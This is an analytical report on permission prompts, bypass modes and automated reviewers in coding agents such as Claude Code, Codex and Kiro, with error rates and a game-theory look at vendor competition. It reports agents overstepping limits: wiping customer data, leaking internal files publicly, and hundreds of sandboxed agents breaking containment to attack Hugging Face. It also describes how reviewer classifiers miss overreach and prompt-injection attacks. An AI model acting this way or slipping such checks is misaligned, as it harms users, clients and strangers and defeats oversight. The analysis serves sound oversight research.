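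A company that makes its employees confirm an agent's risky actions is not being paternalistic, because it is protecting its own property. Wang, Alam and colleagues describe coding agents that pushed internal screenshots to public repositories under employees' accounts. An employee who switched off a prompt before such an action would be giving up protection that belonged to the company, though the company could decide to take the risk itself.

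Lists of harms can hide this difference. *Owner-Harm* (2026) groups damage to an agent's owner with damage to the organisation that deploys it. In one of its cases, a chatbot committed Air Canada to refund terms the airline had not authorised. The airline paid for that, and no customer using the chatbot could have accepted the risk on the airline's behalf. Another of its categories is the disclosure of personal information, which harms the people described in the data as well as the owner who held it.

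Founders who take risks with their own company can also put their customers' data at risk. In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, reported that an agent had wiped out three months of customer data in nine seconds. Baba Aissa (2026) recounts in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that Crane blamed Cursor and the model Claude Opus, among others, while many people online blamed Crane. Whoever was right, the customers had no say in whether an agent could reach their records.

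Some victims have no connection with the user. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents in cybersecurity tests, in sandboxes it had meant to isolate. According to Wang, Alam and colleagues, about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reported that the intruders reached internal datasets and service credentials. No human attacker directed the agents, and no user was present to answer a prompt, so the incident is an argument for stronger sandboxes more than for friction. But it shows that an agent can harm people who did not choose to run it.

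It is hard to tell from the available counts how often the charge of paternalism fits. Wang, Alam and colleagues found 72 incidents that did real-world harm, including 32 that involved data loss, 10 that involved data disclosure and 10 in which an agent broke out of its containment. Disclosure and break-outs often hurt someone other than the user. Lost data might be the user's own holiday photos or a thousand customers' orders, and the catalogue does not sort incidents by victim.

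Running an agent on a disposable machine reduces the risk less than it seems to. Flitsch's container protects his computer, but if it has network access and his credentials, an agent inside it can still delete branches from a team's server or email a client. His claim to be left alone is sound for what happens inside the container, but the agent's actions outside it can affect other people, who don't see the warning in the flag's name.

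Harm to others also changes what follows from Herley's argument. He added up costs and benefits across everyone, but each user decides based on their own. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, who faces an average loss of $2,000 a year, is a freelancer working on a client's database, and $1,900 of that loss falls on the client. Three prompts a day with a 60% catch rate would cost $147 a year and save the two of them $1,200, but only $60 of that saving would go to the freelancer. A freelancer who considers only their own costs and benefits will rationally switch the prompts off, leaving the client worse off.

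In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein accepts that people who reject a nudge may well have good reasons, since it is their life, but he writes that "nudges are not enough" when the harm falls on others. A prompt that anyone can dismiss may therefore be enough for the user's own files but not for other people's.

Protecting third parties does not justify every kind of friction a vendor might impose. Sixty prompts that stop 13.6% of disasters protect a client as poorly as they protect the user, and if they drive the user to bypass mode, the client loses too. A narrower requirement is defensible, under which a developer could turn off every prompt about branches on their own laptop but would still have to confirm before the agent deletes a branch from the shared server.

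## The case for automated review in place of prompts

A command that might wipe a client's database needs to be checked, but the developer doesn't have to do it. Vendors of coding agents propose having a second model review risky actions and interrupting the user for only a few of them. This answers much of Herley's objection, since a check that takes almost none of the user's time can be worth having even if it prevents little harm. Users should also have less reason to turn off all the checks.

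In an example Anthropic gives from its own staff's use of Claude Code, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The automated reviewer blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. A permission prompt could also have stopped the agent, but a product that relies on such prompts would interrupt the user before many harmless actions too.

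### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's version, auto mode, takes each action through a fixed series of steps and stops at the first one that decides whether the action can go ahead. Suppose again that a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches".

Claude Code first applies the user's standing rules. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule brings up a permission prompt, and an allow rule usually lets the action run. Auto mode suspends allow rules that would let the agent run any code, such as a rule covering every Python command, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise run without review. Claude Code restores these rules when the user leaves auto mode.

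If no rule applies, actions on a safe list, such as reading and searching files, run without review. Edits to files inside the project also skip review, because users can check them later through version control. Edits to a few protected locations, including Claude Code's own configuration, still need review. The agent in the example can therefore look through the project freely.

Everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action in two stages. The first stage decides without reasoning, and Anthropic instructs it to err on the side of blocking. Most actions pass this stage. The second stage reviews the rest and reasons before it decides. It should stop the command that deletes branches from the team's server.

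A more specific request could have changed the outcome. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* says that "force-push this branch" authorises the agent to overwrite that branch's history, while "clean up the repo" does not. By the same logic, the deletion should go ahead if the user has named the remote branches. A few rules, such as the one against sending secrets or code to outsiders, hold even when the user asks for an exception.

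The classifier reads the user's messages, the agent's commands and the project's instruction file. It does not read the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve a command and an attacker's text cannot reach it directly. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier therefore lacks some relevant facts. If the agent cancels "job abc123", for example, the classifier may not be able to tell whether the agent looked up that name or made it up. Anthropic has since filled some of these gaps. Claude Code now checks for unsaved work before running a command that could discard it, and passes the result to the classifier.

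When the reviewer blocks an action, the session continues. Claude Code tells the agent that the action was refused and that it should look for a safer way forward instead of working around the refusal. In the example, the agent might delete only the local branches or ask the user which branches to remove. The user sees a notice and can approve the blocked action from a list of recent denials.

After the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to prompting. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. This limits how long an agent can keep attempting something the reviewer has refused, and helps a user whose harmless work the reviewer keeps blocking. The fallback has become weaker when no user is there to answer. In March, Claude Code ended such a run at the limit, but by September it only refused the action and let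 the agent continue.

### Codex and Kiro

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. A Codex agent can work inside its sandbox without review, but it must ask before doing anything outside it, such as deleting branches from the server or editing a file outside the project. With Auto-review, a second Codex agent answers these requests in place of the user. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the sandbox stays the same.

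Codex's reviewer has more information than Anthropic's because it can read the results of the agent's commands and run its own read-only checks. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) compares the reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, and reports that Qwen Code's follows Anthropic's approach, with two stages and no access to command results. The vendors have evidently not settled whether a reviewer does better with more information or with less exposure to untrusted text.

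When the reviewer denies an action, Codex gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a materially safer route or ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews, end the agent's turn. A user who disagrees can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer also checks the retry and may deny it again.

Amazon's coding agent Kiro followed in November. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) describes how Kiro applies the user's rules and sends any action they don't cover to a model, currently one of Anthropic's. The model can allow the action, block it, or pass it to the user if it cannot decide. Defenders of friction want an agent to ask when the user's intention is uncertain. Passing undecided actions to the user brings "Approve for me" closer to this than the other two systems, but it works only if the model detects its own uncertainty.

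| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review | Kiro "Approve for me" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model reviews | Actions no rule settles, except safe reads and most edits in the project | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary | Actions no rule covers |
| When the user gets a question | When the agent finds no safer route, or after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | When the agent finds no safer route | When the model is unsure, or after 3 blocked steps in a row |
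| On by default? | Yes, since August 2026 | No, as of June 2026 | No |

### What the error rates measure

A reviewer can block harmless actions or miss dangerous ones. In March, Anthropic tested auto mode for both errors on 10,000 real actions by agents working for its employees, 52 real cases of overreach and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

| Error | Cases | First stage alone | Both stages |
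|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless action blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreach missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented data leak missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts wrongful blocks from about 850 in 10,000 to about 40, but it also releases some dangerous actions that the first stage caught. Anthropic chose this balance to keep agents working without interruption. A vendor more worried about missing dangerous actions could send everything the first stage flagged to the user, but this would bring back many prompts.

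Anthropic called the 17% miss rate "the honest number", but it is based on only about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. The cases also came only from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. They therefore exclude overreach that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a model to notice too.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. This fits the argument by Wang, Li and Tian that only the user knows some of the relevant facts. The title of *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* suggests a partial remedy, which is to tell the checker exactly what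 the user has authorised. But someone still has to work out what the user has authorised, and a vague request may not specify it.

A classifier also can't stop an action it never reviews. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, an outside team gave Claude Code deliberately ambiguous tasks, and 93 of the 253 actions that changed something were file edits that skipped the classifier. This account is second-hand and the tasks were chosen to be difficult, so the share in ordinary work could be quite different. Still, the rule that exempts edits in the project from review assumes that users will look at them afterwards.

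OpenAI's figures mostly concern interruptions. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at the company, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. They went to Auto-review instead, which approved 713 and denied 7. After the denials, Codex found a safer route in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3.

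The snapshot shows how little friction remains, but not how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. A reviewer that approved everything would have produced even less friction. OpenAI tested safety on invented cases, and Auto-review denied 90.3% of those involving overeager agents. This doesn't establish that Auto-review is better than Anthropic's reviewer, which caught 83% of real overeager cases, because invented cases may be easier to catch.

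Giri and Raina report on a week of Kiro's use inside Amazon. Rules settled about 70% of actions, and a model reviewed the other 30%. Roughly 97% of the reviewed actions needed no answer from the user, about 2% went to the user, and the model blocked under 1%. That would be about 60 questions per 10,000 actions, compared with 3 in OpenAI's snapshot. Kiro had previously asked before 15.8% of actions in terminal sessions, or 1,580 per 10,000, so even the reviewer that asks most often has removed nearly all the prompts. Giri and Raina give no rate for missed dangers.

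Another test compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's reviewers on prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned it from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode. Against an OpenAI model in Codex, 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review and 19.03% with Full Access, which has no reviewer.

This is weak evidence for auto mode, because the latest Claude models had let through only 0.09% of attacks on average in bypass mode, so their reviewer had almost nothing left to stop. The OpenAI results are better evidence for automated review in general, because the reviewer stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison, so the gap may have changed.

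### From research preview to default

The research preview in March began on Anthropic's Team plan, and users had to switch auto mode on themselves. Anthropic made it available to all Claude Code users on 10 July. On 7 August it announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, a change that Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* on the day. Users who had chosen another default kept it, though Claude Code might ask once whether they wanted to switch. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers on these plans for the extra computing the classifier uses.

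Companies on the Enterprise plan and developers paying by usage still had to opt in, but Anthropic's documentation as of 2 December lists auto mode as the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code, whatever the plan. In October, Anthropic announced the change for most of its other Claude apps, again starting with Pro, Max and Team. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing the default for their organisations.

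Ganglani (2026) objects in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* that the change "may have loosened your team's safety posture without anyone signing off on it". It is hard to call the August change secret, because Anthropic announced it a week ahead. Claude Code also shows a notice the first time the new default puts a user in auto mode. But the notice appears only once, at the top of a session, and the person who sees it may not be responsible for the team's security.

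Whether the change loosened oversight depends on what a team did before. For developers who read every prompt, it replaced their judgement with a classifier's, and Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for such users. It added a check for those who had approved everything or used bypass mode. Anthropic's argument for the new default therefore rests on how the average user behaves. According to Willison, Cat Wu of Anthropic said at a conference in the summer that auto mode was far safer than "the average human reviewer" for the main risks.

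### Harm in flagged sessions

An experiment in which paid testers stopped 13.6% of planted dangerous commands and auto mode blocked 89% supports Wu's comparison. Evidence from real use, where people work on their own projects and mistakes have consequences, also supports it.

From May to June 2026, Anthropic examined sessions its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of the harm (deleting rows from a production database scores 7) and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among sessions under manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

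These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they do not mean that 6.3% of ordinary sessions end in serious harm. Harm may not even have been more common under manual approval. Suppose people ran equally many sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions, 63 of them with serious harm. If the same systems flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because long unattended runs contain more that looks suspicious, and 63 of those also involved serious harm, the auto mode figure would be 2.4% even though the two modes were equally dangerous. If the systems instead flagged auto mode sessions less often than manual ones, the real advantage of auto mode would be larger than it looks. Anthropic published neither the number of flagged sessions nor the share flagged in each mode.

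Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was not yet the default. Developers may well have preferred manual approval when changing a live database, and those sessions had more opportunity to do damage. This would make manual approval look worse than it is. But people may also have used auto mode for longer and more ambitious tasks, which would make auto mode look worse than it is. It is hard to say which effect is stronger.

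Even if auto mode did reduce harm, the classifier's judgement may not explain all of the reduction. Auto mode also suspends users' broadest allow rules. If sessions with such rules counted as manually approved, some of the reduction could come from suspending those rules, which a vendor could do without a classifier.

The comparison is evidence against the fear that auto mode would be much more destructive than the prompts it replaced, but it doesn't show how much harm a given user would avoid by switching. A better test would randomly assign new users to one mode or the other and count serious harms per session, whether or not they were flagged. If that isn't possible, Anthropic could compare the weeks before and after 14 August among users who had never chosen a mode, since most of them moved to auto mode because the default changed rather than because their work did.

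### A reviewer that users do not see

Automated review may make users complacent too. A person who answers prompts at least glances at some of what the agent is doing. In auto mode, the user sees mainly the blocks, and a miss may go unnoticed for weeks. Gusto, a company that adopted auto mode, found at least one block in about 10% of its sessions. Its engineers would have regularly seen evidence that the reviewer was working, but no comparable sign of how often it failed.

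Auto mode also removes other occasions for users to pay attention. According to Anthropic's documentation, it nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, though such questions are one way to find out what a vague request meant. Vendors also promote automated review as a way to leave agents running for hours, which invites risk compensation. Suppose a user clicking through prompts misses 86% of dangerous actions, as the testers did, and the reviewer misses 17%. If the user then hands over five times as much risky work, about as many dangerous actions get through as before, though this may still be worthwhile because the user also gets five times as much done.

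The published tests measure how well the reviewer performs, not how people behave once they rely on it. One case suggests that some users still judge when to check the work themselves. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at Nuro, an autonomous driving company, who runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to. When the agent reviews a colleague's code for him, he goes back to approving each comment before it goes out. This is sensible, because a mistake there would affect someone else. But Anthropic was presenting a satisfied customer, and it probably would not have featured a careless one.

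Users can partly inspect the reviewer. One command prints all of auto mode's rules, and OpenAI publishes the policy that Auto-review follows. But a model interprets these rules, so someone who has read them still can't be sure what it will decide. The rules also change. In spring, Claude Code blocked the agent from pushing changes straight to a project's main branch, but by autumn it allowed this by default.

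Individual decisions are harder still to examine. Since version 2.1.208, most blocks in Claude Code have shown the fixed text "Blocked by classifier" instead of an explanation. A user who opens the list of denials must then judge the action without knowing why the reviewer blocked it. Anthropic has fixed some smaller problems. Since 30 October, users can no longer approve a blocked action from this list unless they can read it in full, according to the changelog (Anthropic, 2026). On 3 November, Anthropic added a notice for when the check returns no answer about an action by a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts). Previously, the main view showed nothing in these cases.

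Both vendors warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review offers no protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because it reviews only the requests the agent chooses to make at the sandbox boundary. When Anthropic announced the new default, it still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. It has relaxed its advice on isolation, however. At the launch in March, it recommended using auto mode in isolated environments, but by September its documentation listed isolation as an optional extra.

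Advice to review high-stakes changes only helps users who know one is coming. The classifier blocks production deployments and database migrations by default, but it allows them if the request is specific enough, and a developer can ask for a migration without realising what it will destroy. A firmer safeguard available in auto mode is an ask rule, which brings up a prompt whatever the classifier decides. The example in Anthropic's documentation covers every "git push" command, so it would catch the deletion of branches from the server but also interrupt every routine push. A rule limited to deletions would interrupt far less often, but users have to write it themselves.

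## Does competition drive friction out of agent products?

A developer who is tired of permission prompts can move to a rival product, turn the prompts off, or keep clicking "allow" without reading. The vendor loses a customer only in the first case. In the other two it still gets paid, but the prompts no longer make the developer check anything. Anyone who argues that competition will drive friction out of agent products therefore has to explain which response vendors fear, and most of the good evidence is about the two in which they keep the customer.

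### Leaving, switching off and clicking through

The evidence on whether prompts drive users away is anecdotal. Anthropic and Amazon published usage figures when they explained why they were introducing automated reviewers, but those figures cover only people who were still using their products. Neither company said how many users had left because of prompts.

In the forum thread *Tool/command allow-list gone in 2.0?*, a user of the coding tool Cursor threatened to cancel for good unless the allowlist returned. The allowlist is a list of commands that the agent may run without asking, and the user could no longer find it after an update in autumn 2025. The remaining choices were to approve every command by hand, run commands in a sandbox, or let the agent run everything. The user called approving every test run "a huge step backwards" and the run-everything option "totally unacceptable".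 Someone replying for Cursor pointed to an older setting that restored the list, and the user switched to that.

This user was angry about losing a middle option, and disliked having no friction even more than having too much. Others in the thread agreed, and one complained that even in the sandbox the agent could commit code that nobody had reviewed. In a similar thread, *No option to use allowlist without sandbox*, a user objected on principle to a model running code on its own. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), which tracks changes to vendors' documentation, Cursor again listed an allowlist among its three main modes by June 2026. A few forum posts don't show how many customers a vendor would lose either way, but they suggest that removing control can also drive users away.

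OpenClaw, the open-source agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, may have won users by asking for approval less often, since one version of its documentation says it runs commands without prompts by default. Its popularity alone would be weak evidence for this, because people may have liked that they could modify it or that it would take on their whole inbox. We would need to know whether they had turned down a similar agent because it asked too often.

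There is much more evidence on the other two responses, nearly all of it from vendors.

| Product | Period | What the vendor counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | March 2026 | Permission prompts that users approved | 93% |
| Claude Code | August 2026 | Permission prompts that users approved | 97% |
| Claude Code | June 2026 | Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode | 25% |
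| Claude Code | June 2026 | Users who had used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Kiro | One week, published November 2026 | Permission prompts that users approved | 97.1% |
| Kiro | One week, published November 2026 | Terminal sessions that started with all tools trusted | 13.4% |

The 62% includes both developers who never see a prompt and those who once told Claude Code to stop asking about a harmless command. The figures on standing rules are more worrying. Anthropic reported that 49.5% of active terminal users had written a rule by hand that let some shell commands run without asking, and that this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. It also reported that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules that amounted to nearly the same thing, such as one allowing every Python command. It is unclear whether the last two figures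 are shares of all active users or only of those with rules, so somewhere between a quarter and a half of active users had rules that let almost anything run.

High approval rates are hard to interpret, because even a perfectly attentive user would approve 99% of prompts if only one in a hundred concerned something they should refuse. The refusal rate in Claude Code fell from 7% to 3% between March and August, which could mean that users had become less attentive, that the agent had become better at proposing sensible actions, or that the mix of users had changed. Anthropic thinks most prompts concern safe, routine commands. The rates do show that a typical prompt only delays the task, and the delay annoys users. Giri and Raina quote a Kiro customer who wrote that constantly approving actions "kills momentum", and a colleague at Amazon who had needed 15 approvals for basic things like listing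 files.

### What experienced users do

Experienced users appear to skip approval prompts more often than new users do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code users who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. This suggests that people don't generally switch prompts off out of impatience in their first week and turn them back on after a scare.

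Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. Anthropic concludes that as people learn, they move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

This is a reasonable account of how people supervise ordinary work, but interrupting an agent doesn't help if it has already done something that can't be undone. The reasons people interrupt also have little to do with danger. They did so most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

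The curve also provides little information about users who left. Someone who tried Claude Code, hated the prompts and moved to another product would never reach 750 sessions. If many people did that, the remaining users would be unusually tolerant of prompts, yet even they increasingly avoided them. But people who use an agent hundreds of times may also differ from occasional users in their skill, the kind of work they do, or whether they have a disposable machine to run it on, so experience may not explain the change in behaviour.

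People also supervise agents less on harder tasks. When other companies' agents acted through Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. That is a problem for a vendor that relies on frequent prompts, because customers want agents particularly for long tasks.

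### How bypass modes spread

Cursor (2024) announced in its changelog on 17 December 2024 that its agent could run terminal commands automatically in a new "Yolo Mode" (short for "you only live once"). In early 2025, Cursor's *Agent is Ready and UI Refresh* update extended the mode to external tools that users connect to the agent.

Docker's *YOLO Mode* (2026) says that Claude Code came next and that the option was standard in most coding agents by 2026. Docker has an interest in the practice because it sells sandboxes for running agents this way, but its list of switches is easy to check.

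| Product | How users turn approval off | On record by |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | "Yolo Mode", later "Run Everything" | December 2024 |
| Claude Code | --dangerously-skip-permissions | October 2025, if Docker has the order right |
| Codex | --dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox, or --yolo | October 2025 |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | --yolo, or Ctrl+Y during a session | September 2026 |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | --allow-all, or --yolo | September 2026 |
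| Kiro | trust-all-tools | November 2026 |

Only Cursor's date is a launch date. The other options had appeared by the dates given, and some are probably much older. Docker also lists Codex's --full-auto, but this is not a bypass mode. According to OpenAI's *README / docs refactor* (2025), it kept the agent in a sandbox and asked the user before letting the agent leave.

As the modes spread, some vendors attached strong warnings to them. Cursor's first announcement was cheerful and had no warning. The code change that added the Codex flag, OpenAI's *feat*, describes it as "EXTREMELY DANGEROUS" and meant only for machines that have another sandbox around them. OpenAI's documentation now marks the combination "not recommended", and Anthropic calls its own flag "unsafe in most situations". Cursor recommends Run Everything to people who "accept the risk and want zero prompts", according to the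 wording reproduced in Tech Dev Notes (2026).

These warnings do the vendor little harm, because it can satisfy impatient customers and still say that it advised against the option. Cursor's wording shifts the most risk to the user.

The spread of these modes fits the idea that vendors copy one another to avoid losing users, though they could also have responded independently to the same complaints. An early 2026 request to Google's Antigravity, a code editor with a built-in agent, is more direct evidence that users compare products. In *[Feature Request] True YOLO Mode* (2026), a user complained that confirmations still appeared even on the most permissive settings, and asked for an option like Claude Code's. Someone replied, promising to file the request.

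By then another user had found the bug that caused the extra confirmations and had published a patch to remove them. Google had meant its permissive setting to skip these prompts, so the episode isn't an example of a vendor giving up friction on principle. But it does show how little control a vendor has over an agent that runs on the user's own computer. One determined user can alter the software and share the change with everyone else, so a bypass mode can exist even if no rival offers one.

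Bypass has nevertheless remained an option in these products rather than the usual default. Cursor had made automated review its default by June 2026, two months before Anthropic changed its default. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* advertised "fewer approval prompts and safer execution". Vendors evidently think they can sell safety if it doesn't interrupt users.

### How much friction users will accept

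Usage data show how people treated frequent, mostly pointless prompts, but they are weaker evidence of how people would treat better ones. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners directly. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026, then collected 115 survey responses, 107 of which covered permission requests.

Of those 107, 22.4% said they refused blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time, while 20.6% approved requests by default. Almost half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, a third skimmed them, and a third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that stopping "every 10 seconds" to click something defeated the point of being faster. This person sometimes went straight to bypassing permissions.

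The answers varied much more with the kind of action. Most respondents (76.6%) said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than other requests. For deletions, 69.2% were less willing to grant permission, and 23.4% would never grant it. More than half wanted finer control over what the agent could access. So the customers who dislike being asked about everything are largely the same people who want to be asked about deletions.

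Salerno's team recruited through professional contacts, Reddit and social media, and people with strong views on permissions were probably more likely to answer. Respondents also tend to describe their own behavior favorably, and few would admit to skimming a request that turned out to matter. Careful reading by half of developers is hard to reconcile with approval rates of 97% unless nearly all requests are harmless. The 22.4% figure suggests that a real minority wants friction, but it shouldn't be taken as an estimate of that minority's size.

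Users who try both kinds of agent can also prefer the one with more friction. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) started with eight people who used commercial agents for tasks such as booking travel and filling in spreadsheets. Seven disliked waiting until the end to check the result. But checking every step was no better, and one participant said, "I'd rather do it myself."

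Zhou and colleagues noticed that people typically dealt with an agent's mistakes by confirming whether the work so far was right, tracing the error to the step where it began, correcting that step, and having the agent redo everything after it. A late check leaves more work to search through and redo, while each extra check takes time even if nothing is wrong. The researchers built a model that places checks to minimise the user's expected total time. They then had 48 people supervise agents and repair their mistakes, with checks placed this way and with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks cut the time to finish a task by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 people (81%) preferred them.

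Users like this friction and it makes them faster, so a vendor could add it without help from regulators. It works because the mistakes were common. Suppose a check takes 30 seconds and catching an error early saves ten minutes of rework. The check then saves time overall if it finds an error more than once in 20 attempts. A prompt meant to stop an agent from deleting a company's database may catch an error only once in several thousand. That prompt may well be worth more, because the loss would be so large, but the person answering it sees only the 30-second delay. Zhou's results therefore support intermediate checks on the quality of the work much more than they support prompts against rare disasters.

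A vendor that wanted to keep the second kind of prompt would need fewer prompts than agents commonly show now. Anthropic estimated in a February study that only 0.8% of the actions other companies' agents took through its models were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the same held for Kiro, which used to ask before 15.8% of actions, a version that asked only before irreversible ones would show about one twentieth as many prompts. The true ratio could be quite far from that, because a model classified the actions and the two samples surely contain different mixes of work. Still, competition may be removing a great many prompts that nobody needs.

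### Why each vendor might drop friction anyway

The worry is that competition will remove the few valuable prompts along with the rest. The example below illustrates the argument with two vendors who sell similar agents and decide separately whether to keep a prompt before irreversible actions. Each cell shows invented profits, with vendor A's first and vendor B's second.

| | B keeps friction | B drops friction |
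|---|---|---|
| A keeps friction | 10, 10 | 5, 14 |
| A drops friction | 14, 5 | 8, 8 |

If both keep the prompt, each earns 10. If only A drops it, some of B's customers switch to A's smoother product, so A earns 14 and B earns 5. If both drop it, neither gains customers from the other, and each earns 8 because more accidents make buyers wary of agents in general.

If B keeps the prompt, A earns 14 by dropping it and 10 by keeping it. If B drops the prompt, A earns 8 by dropping it and 5 by keeping it. A therefore does better by dropping the prompt whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both drop it and earn 8, although both would earn 10 if both kept it. Neither can get back to 10 alone, because a vendor that restores the prompt while the other does not falls from 8 to 5. A vendor who believes in the prompt has the same payoffs as one who doesn't.

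Now suppose that dropping the prompt costs a vendor 5, for example because it has to pay for some of the accidents that follow.

| | B keeps friction | B drops friction |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps friction | 10, 10 | 5, 9 |
| A drops friction | 9, 5 | 3, 3 |

If B keeps the prompt, A now earns 10 by keeping it and 9 by dropping it. If B drops it, A earns 5 by keeping it and 3 by dropping it. A therefore does better by keeping the prompt in both cases. This holds for any added cost above 4, which is what a vendor gains by being the only one to drop the prompt. A cost below 3 doesn't change either vendor's choice. Between 3 and 4, each vendor wants to do the opposite of the other, so one would keep the prompt and serve cautious customers while the other dropped it. A cost in this range might therefore divide the market and leave the riskiest users with the product that protects them least.

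It is unclear how well this describes real vendors, because the temptation of 14 depends on customers moving to a rival, the response with the weakest evidence. Anthropic does offer a figure that would give customers a reason to move. It says that among companies on its Team and Enterprise plans that have adopted auto mode, people who use it "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests). If fewer prompts caused this increase, a product that kept the prompts would be very hard to sell.

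Removing prompts probably doesn't explain most of the 25% gain. The 60 quick prompts a day in the earlier example take up only about 29 of the 1,760 hours in a working year, so eliminating them would raise output by less than 2%. If each prompt also broke the user's concentration for a minute, the gain would be about 16%, still well short of 25%. The rest might come from agents that keep working overnight, or from differences between users, since the keen users who turn auto mode on presumably produced more pull requests even before they did so. Anthropic gives no method for the figure, and "ship" may not mean that anyone merged the work. Prompting only before irreversible actions would take a small fraction of the time that 60 prompts a day do.

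The argument is also weaker because customers who dislike the prompt can turn it off in real products, whereas in the table they have to leave. Suppose few customers then bother to switch vendors, so a vendor that drops the prompt alone earns 9 instead of 14, and the rival that keeps it earns 9 instead of 5. If its rival keeps the prompt, a vendor earns 10 by keeping it and 9 by dropping it. If its rival drops the prompt, the vendor earns 9 by keeping it and 8 by dropping it. Both vendors therefore keep the prompt on by default, without any penalty, and let users turn it off.

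Competition would then keep the prompt in the product, but many users would go without it. This fits the record of 2024 to 2026 better than the original table does, at least until vendors began replacing prompts with reviewers. But users who remove the prompt themselves are as exposed as if the vendor had dropped it, and so are their clients.

The most doubtful number in the table may be the 8. It rests on the assumption that vendors suffer when all of them drop friction, and they might not. If quicker agents became more popular, and the accidents fell mainly on customers and strangers, the vendors might earn 11 each by dropping the prompt together. In the original table, an agreement could solve the vendors' problem, since each would be glad to keep the prompt if the other did. With 11 in place of 8, they would have no reason to sign one, and only someone outside the industry could change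 the result.

### When competition raises spending on safety

Tsoy (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion using a formal model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. In the model, one company supplies a language model to several competing firms, which use it in their businesses. Tsoy's example is travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice, which costs the agencies money. The supplier and the agencies can each pay for extra safety training, and the supplier's training benefits everyone.

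Each firm picks the level of safety s that minimises the sum of two costs, A × b / s^β and λ × s. The first is the profit it loses to accidents, where b measures how expensive accidents are, A measures how strongly the firm's profit responds to its costs, and β measures how quickly training reduces accidents. The second is the price of the training, at λ per unit. A little more safety stops being worthwhile when the two effects balance, which happens at

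s = (β × b × A / λ)^(1/(1+β)).

Competition enters through A, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take business from its rivals. Taking business from a rival adds nothing to the industry's total profit, but it gives each firm an extra reason to invest in safety. Tsoy finds that firms therefore generally choose more safety than would maximise that total.

Tsoy does not find that more competition means more safety. In his formulas, with moderately similar products (0.5 on his scale from 0 to 1) and β = 1, each of two firms aims for a safety level about 15% above the one that would be most profitable for the industry. With five firms, the excess is about 53%, but each firm aims for about 17% less safety than each of the two did, because it earns less and has less to protect. The excess grows only because the industry's most profitable level falls even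 faster.

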